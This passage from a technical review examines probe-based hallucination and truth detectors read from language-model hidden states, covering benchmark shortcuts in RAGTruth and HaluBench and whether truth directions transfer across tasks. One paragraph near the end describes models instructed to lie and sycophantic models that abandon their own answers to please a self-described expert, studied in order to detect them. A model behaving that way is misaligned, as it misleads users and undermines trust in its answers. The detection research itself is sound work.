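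Poulis and colleagues provide independent evidence on why the question works. They put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In some layers, the truth direction for simple city statements in this format was nearly perpendicular to the one for bare statements, so a detector trained on one format may fail on the other. Different questions about truth gave closely aligned directions. When they dropped the final "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. This suggests that the detector should read the hidden state when the model is about to answer.

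The questions also improved some transfers. At layer 25, detectors trained on two-operation equations averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on simple city statements, to which they had transferred only weakly without a question. Neutral instructions and random words ("Green table running bright") did not have this effect. No question made detectors work on the counting statements.

### Letting the model reason before its states are read

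Srey and colleagues go a step further with their own method, IRIS. They ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check a statement step by step and to state how confident it is that the statement is correct. The detector reads the last hidden state of this written check. It needs no human labels, because the stated confidence, a number $\tilde{y}$ between 0 and 1, serves as the pseudo-label. To limit the harm from wrong pseudo-labels, the training target mixes this number with the detector's current prediction $\hat{y}$:

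$$t = \beta\,\tilde{y} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{y}.$$

IRIS averaged 90.4% accuracy on the True-False topics and a set of generated sentences, slightly above the 89.7% of a SAPLMA detector trained with true labels. When trained on only 32 statements that the language model had written, IRIS still reached 86.3%.

Srey and colleagues also trained a detector on the same hidden states as IRIS but with true labels. It scored higher than SAPLMA, which uses the hidden states from the bare statement, by 1.6 points on True-False, 3.4 on HaluEval2 (ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions) and 4.2 on HELM. Using the states from after the language model has checked the statement therefore helps slightly, even when the training and test data match.

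In the transfer test, IRIS was trained on one subset at a time. The first two subsets in the table come from True-False, the next two from HaluEval2 and the last two from HELM. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Trained on | Animals | Cities | Biomedicine | Education | Falcon | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 80.2 | 91.8 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| Cities | 73.8 | 93.8 | 57.8 | 68.0 | 57.1 | 65.2 |
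| Biomedicine | 74.3 | 87.0 | 59.6 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Education | 73.3 | 89.0 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 67.8 |
| Falcon | 79.7 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 67.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-J | 74.8 | 83.9 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 69.6 |

Detectors trained on one subset and tested on another were on average 3.1 points less accurate than detectors trained on the test subset's own data. The largest drop, 10.5 points, came from training on cities and testing on Falcon's text. These losses are small for this field, and they cover changes of source as well as topic. But four of the six subsets start below 70%, which leaves less room to fall. The test sets are also small. Falcon's percentages fit a set of about 105 sentences, so one sentence changes accuracy by nearly a point. Srey and colleagues did not run the same test on hidden states from bare statements, without the written check, so the table doesn't show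 how much of the stability comes from that check.

This design should transfer well because the model has already written out a verdict by the time the detector reads the hidden state, and recognizing a verdict is much the same task for animals as for medicine. However, the detector also inherits the model's mistakes. Srey and colleagues found that the model's own answer after step-by-step reasoning was already 87.5% accurate on True-False, so the detector added about three points. It was more useful with weak models. On one with 0.5 billion parameters, IRIS beat the model's stated confidence by 12 points. IRIS is also much slower than SAPLMA, because the model must generate a chain of reasoning for each statement, while SAPLMA needs only a single pass.

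## Shortcuts in benchmark datasets

The way researchers build a benchmark can introduce shortcuts, such as a difference in task, length or wording between hallucinated and correct items. Two studies argue that such shortcuts explain many of the field's high scores. Dubanowska and colleagues examined RAGTruth closely, and *PARALLAX* compared many methods on six datasets.

### RAGTruth's three tasks

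*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains one response from each of six language models to each of 2,965 prompts. Two annotators labelled each response and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination. The table shows the share of responses that contained hallucinations.

| Task | What the model had to write | All six models | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | An overview of a restaurant or bar, from a structured record and customer reviews | 0.69 | 0.86 |
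| Question answering | An answer to an everyday question, from three retrieved passages | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Summarization | A summary of a news article | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Data-to-text has the highest rate partly because of its input format. The record lists details such as parking, Wi-Fi and outdoor seating in JSON, a structured data format. Some fields are empty, and models often treat an empty field as "no", which the annotators counted as a hallucination. Models also contradict filled-in fields. For example, one response advertises free Wi-Fi at an Indian restaurant that is listed as having no Wi-Fi.

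### A rule that uses only the task

Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. It ignores what the response says, so it can't tell a faithful restaurant description from an invented one. They compared it with published AUROCs for three detectors on RAGTruth's test set:

| Language model | Task rule | SAPLMA | SEP | ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
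| Llama-2-7B | 0.712 | 0.704 | 0.714 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.728 | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.752 |

SEP is a linear detector that estimates how much a model's sampled answers would disagree with each other. ReDeEP was the strongest published method on this benchmark. It combines measurements of how much the model attends to the supplied documents and how much its internal layers add from its stored knowledge. It has no trained classifier, but its settings need tuning on labelled data.

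The rule's score follows from the counts. The test set has 150 Llama-2-7B responses per task, and the published figures imply that 123 of the data-to-text responses, 52 of the answers and 51 of the summaries contain hallucinations. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of 224 correct ones (12.1%). For a detector that gives only yes-or-no flags, with ties counted as half,

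$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.544 - 0.121) = 0.712.$$

A hidden-state detector could easily learn the same rule. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on the last layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to recognize prompts with JSON data, and the classifier had an AUROC of 1.0.

A detector tested on several models' responses may also use the identity of the model that wrote each response as a shortcut, because the models differ greatly in how often they hallucinate. GPT-4 hallucinated in about 14% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 66%. Based on the counts that Niu and colleagues give, a rule that scored each response by the average hallucination rate for its task and model would have an AUROC of about 0.84 on the whole corpus.

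This casts doubt on the best RAGTruth result so far in this report, the 0.88 to 0.89 that Rathmayr and colleagues measured on responses from all six models. A large part of those scores could come from recognizing the task and each model's style. Their separate scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo were above 0.8, but the task rule alone gets 0.78 and 0.76 on those two models.

### Scores within each task

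A score close to the task rule's doesn't prove that a detector uses the task. Testing on one task at a time is more informative, because the task is then the same for every response. Dubanowska and colleagues did this for Llama-2-7B, using their own runs of SAPLMA and logistic regression:

| Detector | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summarization | All tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
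| ReDeEP | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

SAPLMA and ReDeEP score much better on the pooled data than on any single task. This is possible because AUROC compares pairs of hallucinated and correct responses, and in about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test set, the two responses come from different tasks. ReDeEP's published scores imply that it ranks about 80% of these mixed pairs correctly, compared with 79% for the task rule. On pairs from the same task, ReDeEP's average AUROC is only 0.55.

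SAPLMA does better on some other models. On Mistral-7B's responses, it scored 0.89 for question answering, 0.70 for summarization and 0.58 for data-to-text. On summaries by Phi-3.5 Mini, a small Microsoft model, it scored 0.81. So for some models, hidden states do help detect hallucinations within a task. But response length could account for part of these scores, since Niu and colleagues found that longer responses generally contained more hallucinated passages.

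In most of the paper's tables, the "AUC" for the logistic regression detector equals its balanced accuracy, apart from rounding. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated items flagged and the share of correct items passed. This match happens when someone computes AUROC from a detector's yes-or-no flags instead of its scores. Unlike an ordinary AUROC, the result depends on the threshold. The figures for SAPLMA don't follow this pattern and seem to be ordinary AUROCs.

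### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested the detectors on SQuAD, where every item is a question about a Wikipedia passage, so a detector can't gain anything by recognizing the task. Each language model answered the questions, and Llama-3-70B labelled the answers by comparing them with SQuAD's reference answers.

For Llama-2-7B, SAPLMA trained on RAGTruth scored 0.552 on SQuAD, and logistic regression scored 0.514. Logistic regression trained on SQuAD scored 0.448 on RAGTruth as a whole and between 0.49 and 0.54 on its separate tasks. It reached 0.686 when trained and tested on SQuAD, so the signal is present in that dataset.

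SAPLMA's score drops from 0.749 on the pooled RAGTruth test set to an average of 0.571 within individual tasks, and to 0.552 on SQuAD. About nine-tenths of the total drop therefore occurs within RAGTruth, before the dataset changes. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that none of the methods transfers, but SAPLMA had learned little about Llama-2-7B's hallucinations that could have transferred.

Logistic regression had a higher average within tasks, 0.66, so its score could fall further. But if its 0.514 is a balanced accuracy, it can't show whether the ranking got worse or the scores only shifted past the threshold. Its low F1 of 0.33 suggests that it put most SQuAD answers into one class, which would keep balanced accuracy near 0.5 even if the ranking were good. SAPLMA's scores certainly shifted, because it flagged essentially every SQuAD answer, and its AUROC suggests that its ranking was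 poor as well.

A change in the definition of hallucination may explain part of the loss, because the SQuAD labels depend on whether an answer matches a short reference.

Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks shows a similar lack of signal. SAPLMA averaged 0.56 when trained and tested on the same task and 0.55 when tested on a different one. It scored higher on data-to-text when trained on summaries (0.65) than when trained on data-to-text itself (0.53).

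Methods without a trained classifier can have the same problem if they need tuning. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP with Llama-3-8B on Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents. It scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

### A text baseline for six datasets

*PARALLAX*, by Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu, tests 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on 11 more models. Its six datasets are HaluEval (general questions), MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set of questions about legal cases, RAGTruth and HaluBench. Each has about 500 items except TruthfulQA, which has 1,634.

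Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that the first four are unsuitable because the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A detector could then respond to differences in wording that have nothing to do with the model's own errors. To measure these differences, they compute

$$s = \cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\mathrm{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight, and the cosine is high when two texts share many words. They report an AUROC of 0.98 for this baseline on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. If a detector scores within 0.05 of the baseline, they treat its result as an artifact.

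This baseline is hard to interpret. The formula as written gives one number for each pair of answers, so it can't rank the hallucinated answer above the correct one. Presumably the code compares each candidate answer with the reference. On any dataset where the correct answers are the references themselves, they would then get the maximum similarity and almost every wrong answer would get less. The AUROC would be high even if nobody could guess the label from the answer alone. A detector in use has no reference answer to compare with, so a fairer baseline would be a classifier trained only on the text of the candidate answers.

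An experiment on HaluEval provides more direct evidence. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detector, DRIFT, applies logistic regression to the differences between hidden states at four depths. It scored 0.96 on the prewritten answers and 0.62 on answers the model generated itself. The drop supports their argument, although generated answers also contain different kinds of errors. Its size is uncertain, because the paper's other tables give DRIFT's score on the original HaluEval as 0.91 and 0.64.

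### Where HaluBench's answers come from

Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their conclusions on the remaining two datasets, which they describe as "live-generated": the model answers freely, and someone labels the answer afterwards. Some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B are:

| Method | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.915 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.911 | 0.46 |
| PRISM | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| MIND, with different pseudo-labels | 0.67 | 0.51 |
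| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text baseline | 0.77 | – |

Researchers have concluded that detectors trained on labels find a real signal in HaluBench, while methods that don't use labels stay near chance. The detectors trained on labels do clearly better, but several of the other methods score 0.67, which is too high to call "near chance".

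HaluBench is mostly not live-generated either. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, built it from six existing datasets:

| Source | Items | Hallucinated | How the wrong answers arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | About half | ChatGPT wrote them on request |
| DROP, FinanceBench, COVID-QA, PubMedQA | 1,000 each | 500 each | GPT-4o changed a detail in a correct answer |
| RAGTruth | 900 | 160 | Six language models made the errors while answering |

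About two-thirds of the benchmark comes from HaluEval, which *PARALLAX* rejects as contaminated. Only the RAGTruth items contain errors that language models made in normal use.

Answer length is a shortcut in HaluEval. Its correct answers come from a question-answering dataset and are often just a name or a date, mostly under 25 characters long, while its wrong answers are typically around 50 characters. One wrong answer is the full sentence "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York", where the correct answer would be "New York City". According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers and a filter kept the more difficult ones, but filtering for difficulty doesn't make the two kinds of answer equally long. The source of an answer hardly predicts its label, since every source except RAGTruth is about evenly split between the two labels. A rule that flagged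 everything from sources other than RAGTruth would have an AUROC of only about 0.54.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that response length alone often matches or beats more sophisticated methods at detecting hallucinations. It also criticizes the common practice of labelling an answer as hallucinated when it shares few words with the reference answer. This can mislabel a correct but wordy answer, so the labels may favour detectors that rely on length.

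Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings* found the problem by mapping HaluBench's answers so that similar texts lie close together. Answers with the same label clustered, even though the map used neither the question nor the passage. Nomic, a data-mapping software company, concluded that one could build a very good classifier from the answer text alone, and traced the clustering to the HaluEval items. It saw no such pattern in the parts that Patronus, an AI evaluation company, had created for HaluBench. However, Nomic wrote the analysis with Patronus and reports no accuracy for a text-only classifier, so its favorable finding about those parts is weaker evidence than the clustering.

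Several results in *PARALLAX* fit the idea that SAPLMA and DRIFT use this shortcut:

- A detector trained on labels can learn that longer answers tend to be wrong. A method without labels has no way to learn this.
- DRIFT reached nearly its full HaluBench score with only 20 training examples. A detector can learn so quickly only from a feature that separates the classes very clearly.
- The size of the language model made little difference. SAPLMA scored 0.895 with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.911 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. When Ravi and colleagues instead asked Llama-3 models to judge the answers, accuracy rose from 70% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 80% for the 70-billion one.

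SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval itself, even though the same shortcut should have helped there. The unusual prompt, which contains both answers, may have hidden the difference in length, but *PARALLAX* doesn't test this. Separate scores for each source within HaluBench would largely settle the question, but the paper gives only one score for the mixture.

The overlap between the datasets also affects the transfer results. DRIFT scored 0.725 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, the highest transfer score between any two of the six datasets. Most of HaluBench consists of HaluEval examples, which is a simpler explanation for the score than the one Hussain and Kantarcioglu give. They cite it as an example of detectors transferring well between datasets of the same kind, even though they class HaluEval and HaluBench as different kinds. Training on HaluBench and testing on RAGTruth gave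 0.522, which is close to guessing.

SAPLMA's training and test items came from the same mixture of sources, so its 0.911 is a good in-distribution score but not evidence that the detector would work on new data.

### Near-chance scores on RAGTruth

In *PARALLAX*, all but two methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which the paper calls the ceiling for detectors in this setting. The exceptions are PRISM and the method that scored 0.78, which measures how much hidden states vary between sampled responses. The other scores are close to chance, which is surprisingly low for a benchmark with such strong shortcuts.

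The sample of 500 RAGTruth responses in *PARALLAX* may have left out the data-to-text items. If so, a detector couldn't have used the strongest shortcut, which is recognizing those items. *PARALLAX* lists RAGTruth's subject matter as news and question answering, and 31% of the sampled responses are hallucinated. That is close to the 29% rate in the full corpus without data-to-text, compared with 43% when data-to-text is included.

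A detector could still take a shortcut by recognizing which model wrote the response. Based on the counts from Niu and colleagues, a rule that used only the model's identity would score about 0.74 on the question-answering and news items. The trained detectors scored near 0.46, which suggests that the sample covered few of the six models, that 400 training examples were too few, or that something went wrong in the experiment.

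The labels in *PARALLAX*'s RAGTruth experiment may not match the text it tested. RAGTruth's human labels apply only to its original responses, none of which came from the paper's 12 models. If Llama-3.3-70B processed those responses, the experiment tested a detector on other models' text, and "live-generated" is the wrong description. If it generated new responses and Hussain and Kantarcioglu kept the old labels, the labels would have little bearing on the new text, and nearly every method would score close to chance. The paper describes a pass over "prompt + response", which suggests that the model processed the original responses, but its diagram of the procedure shows the model generating freely.

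These results can't establish an upper limit on scores, because SAPLMA exceeds that limit with scores of 0.89 and 0.70 within tasks on Mistral-7B's responses. Neither the task nor the identity of the writer can explain those scores.

### Checks for shortcuts

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend starting with a precise definition of the hallucinations to be detected, and then making five checks:

1. Compare the detector with simple rules based on features of the training set, such as the task.
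2. Compare it with a linear detector.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another. This includes methods without a trained classifier, if they have settings to tune.
4. Test whether its scores respect logic. For example, it should reverse its verdict when someone negates a statement, and it should treat "not (A or B)" like "not A and not B".
5. Test whether it can locate the wrong part of a response. RAGTruth's labels allow this because they mark individual passages.

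They also suggest looking for narrower detectors, such as one that detects whether the model has learned about the person or place in a question, instead of a single detector for all hallucinations.

The first check takes little work and would have exposed the problem with pooled RAGTruth scores. It works best when the rules cover everything a detector could recognize, including the response's length, its source and the model that wrote it. Scores should also be reported separately for each task, as Niu and colleagues did when they introduced the benchmark. The third check can find shortcuts that nobody thought to look for, but only if the second dataset doesn't share them. For example, training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench would miss the difference in answer length, because both datasets have it.

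*PARALLAX* adds three checks for any AUROC above 0.85. The first compares the score with the text baseline. The second resamples the test items 1,000 times to see how much the score varies, and requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 0.80. The third shuffles the labels 30 times, after which the score should fall to about 0.5.

Resampling and shuffling the labels can show whether a score is due to luck, but not whether it comes from a shortcut. Answer length predicts the labels in HaluEval, so a detector that uses it scores high in every resample and falls to 0.5 when the labels are shuffled. Only the text baseline tests for shortcuts, and it would be a better test if it were a classifier trained on the answers alone, with the same training and test split as the detector. All three scores that Hussain and Kantarcioglu list as validated are on HaluBench.

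## Whether different tasks share one truth direction

A detector trained on quiz answers often fails on arithmetic or biology questions, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that hidden states contain no common signal of truth, so a detector has to use a different signal for each task and needs labelled data from every new one. The other is that a common signal exists, but a detector trained on a single dataset learns that dataset's shortcuts instead. In that case, a detector trained on enough different datasets should work on new tasks.

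### Two early tests

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, studied three tasks in which Llama-2-13B had to stick to information in its prompt. The model summarized news articles, replied in a conversation using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from lists of attributes. Annotators marked anything in its responses that the prompt did not support. The table gives F1 scores for detectors trained on one task or on an equal mixture of two, always with the same amount of data.

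| Trained on | Tested on summaries | Tested on dialogue | Tested on restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Dialogue | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Restaurants | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| The two other tasks | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Nothing (random flags at the best rate) | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

CH-Wang and colleagues describe this as a lack of generalization, but the results in the last row are more mixed. Detectors trained on other tasks did no better than random flags on restaurants, slightly better than random on dialogue, and nearly as well on summaries as the detector trained on summaries. The 0.06 means the detector caught at most about 6% of the hallucinated descriptions. A badly placed threshold could cause that even if the detector's ranking was good.

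Training detectors on two tasks brought almost no gain over training on the better one alone. CH-Wang and colleagues suggested two explanations. The detectors might be overfitting to features of particular datasets, in which case training on many tasks could help, or there might be no consistent signal to find.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, ran a much larger test on ten datasets and four language models. They counted any error as a hallucination, including mistakes in arithmetic and in working out whom a pronoun refers to. Their detectors read the hidden state at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token.

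In one study, researchers trained a detector on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the scores were above 0.5, but this alone isn't evidence for a common signal, because they scored each transfer as the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. This score can't fall below 0.5, and it counts a fully reversed ranking as a success. They also chose the layer and token that worked best for the test dataset, which favours transfer.

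Orgad and colleagues then compared the transferred detectors with a baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before conversion into a probability. The detectors rarely beat this baseline, and they did so mostly when the training and test datasets required similar skills, such as factual recall or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that truth is encoded in a "skill-specific" way and that language models have several different notions of it.

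The baseline is much easier to beat on some datasets than on others, as these AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct show:

| Dataset | Skill | Detector trained on the same dataset | Lowest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | Factual recall | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Movies | Factual recall | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Winobias | Common sense | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Winogrande | Common sense | 0.84 | 0.48 |
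| NLI | Common sense | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Math | Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.71 |

A transferred detector only needs to score slightly above chance to beat the logits on the common-sense datasets, because the logits are close to chance there. On factual questions, it can carry over a good deal of information and still score below the logits. Even when the two score equally, they may rely on different information. A better test would be to combine them and check whether the combination beats either one alone.

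Some of the "skills" may also be shortcuts. In Winobias, a pronoun refers to one of two professions, and models tend to make mistakes when the correct answer contradicts a gender stereotype. A detector could do well on Winobias just by recognizing such sentences, but this would not help it detect errors in quiz answers.

### Angles between truth directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, make the strongest case for separate directions. Their review of earlier work lists two papers that found good transfer, four with mixed results and five with mostly poor ones. To find out why, they trained logistic regression detectors on language models' answers to questions from seven datasets. Three test general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). The others are SQuAD, BioASQ (biology questions), and SVAMP and GSM8K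 (arithmetic problems). Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The main results are for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The general-knowledge detectors worked on each other's datasets, while those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own. The cosine similarity between the detectors' weight vectors followed a similar pattern. It was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. Across all pairs, it correlated at 0.59 with how well the detectors transferred, so it accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

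Azizian and colleagues call cosines below 0.5 "near-orthogonal", which is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013. Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 would therefore be far more closely aligned than a random pair.

They also trained sparse detectors, whose training penalty sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of datasets, fewer than 15% of the selected features were shared. This is weaker evidence for separate truth directions than it seems, because many features of a hidden state carry similar information and a sparse detector selects among them somewhat arbitrarily. When Lee and colleagues repeated their own sparse selection on different portions of the same dataset, only 4 of the top 20 features appeared every time.

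The tests with mixed training data are more direct. Azizian and colleagues compared several detectors on each dataset:

- The dataset's own detector did best.
- A detector trained on all seven datasets together came close to it.
- Adding up the weights of the seven separate detectors worked about as well as training on all seven.
- A detector trained only on the six other datasets did substantially worse.
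- A weighted combination of the six other detectors, with the weights fitted on labelled examples from the seventh dataset, also did worse than that dataset's own detector.

A more flexible detector, with 16 small neural networks and a gating layer that chose among them, did only as well on an unseen dataset as the linear detector trained on the same six datasets.

The success of adding up the detectors' weights is consistent with either a shared direction or separate ones. Azizian and colleagues take it as a sign that the directions are nearly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But directions that overlap and point the same way reinforce each other. In the extreme case, seven identical detectors add up to the same detector.

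### One dominant direction per dataset

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about separate directions using a different method. They took pairs of correct and hallucinated texts from TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, another dialogue dataset. For each dataset, they calculated the mean difference between the hidden states of the correct and hallucinated texts. The AUROCs below are averages over three language models and three datasets.

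| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean difference alone | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression on the full hidden state | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

They conclude that a single direction carries most of the signal. The first two rows support this, but the third would look the same for any dataset. Removing the mean difference gives the two classes the same average, and logistic regression can learn nothing from classes with equal averages, however much they differ in other ways. The other directions still help the full detector because their noise is correlated with the noise in the main direction. The detector can use them to cancel some of that noise, which raises the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952.

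The mean differences of different datasets had an average cosine of only about 0.12. What this implies for transfer follows from the AUROC formula used earlier. Suppose that the hidden states spread equally in all directions. The best detector for a dataset then points along its mean difference. A detector from another dataset points at an angle $\theta$ to that direction, which multiplies the gap between the average scores by $\cos\theta$ and leaves their spread unchanged. If the dataset's own detector has an AUROC of $a$, the transferred one has

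$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\big(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(a)\big).$$

With $a = 0.834$, $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ is 0.97, so a cosine of 0.12 gives $\Phi(0.12 \times 0.97) = 0.55$. Lee and colleagues report cosines without their sign, so for some pairs the prediction could instead be 0.45. Either way, the detector would be nearly useless. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume equal spread. If the spread were equal, the mean difference alone would have matched the full detector, and it did not.

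Adapting detectors with some labelled data from the new dataset did not recover the lost performance. For Mistral-7B, detectors adapted with 500 examples averaged 0.703, while detectors trained fully on the new dataset reached 0.931.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the directions differ because the datasets contain different types of hallucination. To check that the cause isn't just how each dataset was made, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories. The halves' mean differences had a cosine of 0.849, about seven times the figure between datasets. However, this comparison can't separate the two causes. Despite their different categories, both halves contain the same kinds of question. The same people also wrote the correct and incorrect answers in the same way for both halves, so any shortcut in that writing would be in both.

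The earlier result from Lee and colleagues on generated answers suggests that the source of the text affects the truth direction. A detector scored 0.943 on written TruthfulQA pairs, but the pairs' mean difference scored only 0.477 on the 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. The mean difference for the generated answers had a cosine of −0.095 with that of the pairs, so the two directions were about as unrelated as those of two separate datasets. The benchmark and language model were the same, and the main change was who had written the answers. The types of error may also have differed, since people wrote TruthfulQA's false answers to reflect common misconceptions and a model can make other kinds of mistakes.

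### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried the large mixture of training datasets that CH-Wang and colleagues had proposed. They gathered 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained detectors on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks, and tested them on the other eight, which covered the remaining three tasks: short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. The detectors read the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention operation. This gave at least three points more accuracy than reading whole hidden states.

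Liu and colleagues first trained a detector only on TruthfulQA. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, its accuracy was 82% on new TruthfulQA items and averaged 54% across the eight other datasets. The table shows the accuracy on the same eight after training on the mixture.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% |
| Mean difference, 41 datasets from other tasks | 70.5% |
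| Logistic regression, also with other datasets from the test task | 71.4% |
| Logistic regression, also with the test dataset itself | 79.1% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% |

With Mistral-7B, the mean-difference detector reached 77.1% on the unseen tasks. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but the number of examples per dataset hardly mattered, and ten did about as well as 800. This is what one would expect if shortcuts cause the failures, because a new dataset is likely to contain different shortcuts.

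The third and fourth rows suggest that the datasets also have strong features of their own. Adding other datasets from the same task raised the score by only two points, but adding the test dataset itself raised it by another eight. The contrast is sharpest for XSum, a set of news summaries. Logistic regression scored 64% when trained on other tasks, 66% when another summarization dataset was added, and 90% when XSum itself was added.

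A detector could also gain accuracy on several test sets by detecting GPT-4's style in the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues took the correct answers from the original datasets, but they took only some of the wrong answers from multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4 write many of the others. GPT-4's style can't explain all of this accuracy, because the mean-difference detector also scored 73% on Story Cloze, where both the right and wrong endings to a story come from the dataset.

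A detector trained on errors written for a dataset can do poorly on errors a model makes itself. CH-Wang and colleagues made hallucinated restaurant descriptions by changing the attribute lists so that they no longer matched the text. A detector trained on these had an F1 of 0.99 on others made the same way, but 0.71 on descriptions Llama generated for the same task, the same as flagging at random. The 70% that Liu and colleagues measured is good evidence of transfer between tasks, but it doesn't establish that their detector would catch errors in text a model generates itself.

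### Why perpendicular detectors can agree

Ying and colleagues argue that both camps are partly right. They propose that the same hidden states contain a spectrum of truth directions, some of which work across many domains and others in only one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, with true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Detectors trained on one kind worked well on the others but mostly failed on two kinds of lying. One was the reversed case described earlier, where the model was told to play a dishonest person. The other was sycophancy, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

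Some of the detectors that transferred well were nearly perpendicular to each other. A detector trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, although the cosine between its weights and those of the detector trained on empirical statements was close to zero. This is possible because the hidden states in this experiment had 8,192 numbers but varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions. A detector's weights on the remaining directions barely affect its scores but can change the cosine a lot.

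Two detectors can have nearly perpendicular weights and still produce nearly the same scores. Suppose the hidden states have three independent features with standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1, and the detectors have weights $(1, 5, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 5)$. The cosine between the weights is $1/26$, or about 0.04, but the correlation between the scores is 0.998 because both depend almost entirely on the first feature.

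Ying and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary cosine with one that takes the spread into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of all the test data, true and false together. This is the correlation between the scores that the two detectors give to the test texts. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Such a close fit is less surprising than it sounds. The second detector was trained on the test domain and separates true from false there almost perfectly, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as being right. Like the AUROC formula, this measure can't predict transfer to a domain without labels.

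Cosines between directions ignore the spread of the data, which weakens the argument that low cosines show separate truth directions. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues found therefore don't prove that their detectors measured different things. The same problem applies to Lee and colleagues' cosines, although they compared mean differences instead of trained weights. It doesn't affect the failed transfers, which both groups measured directly.

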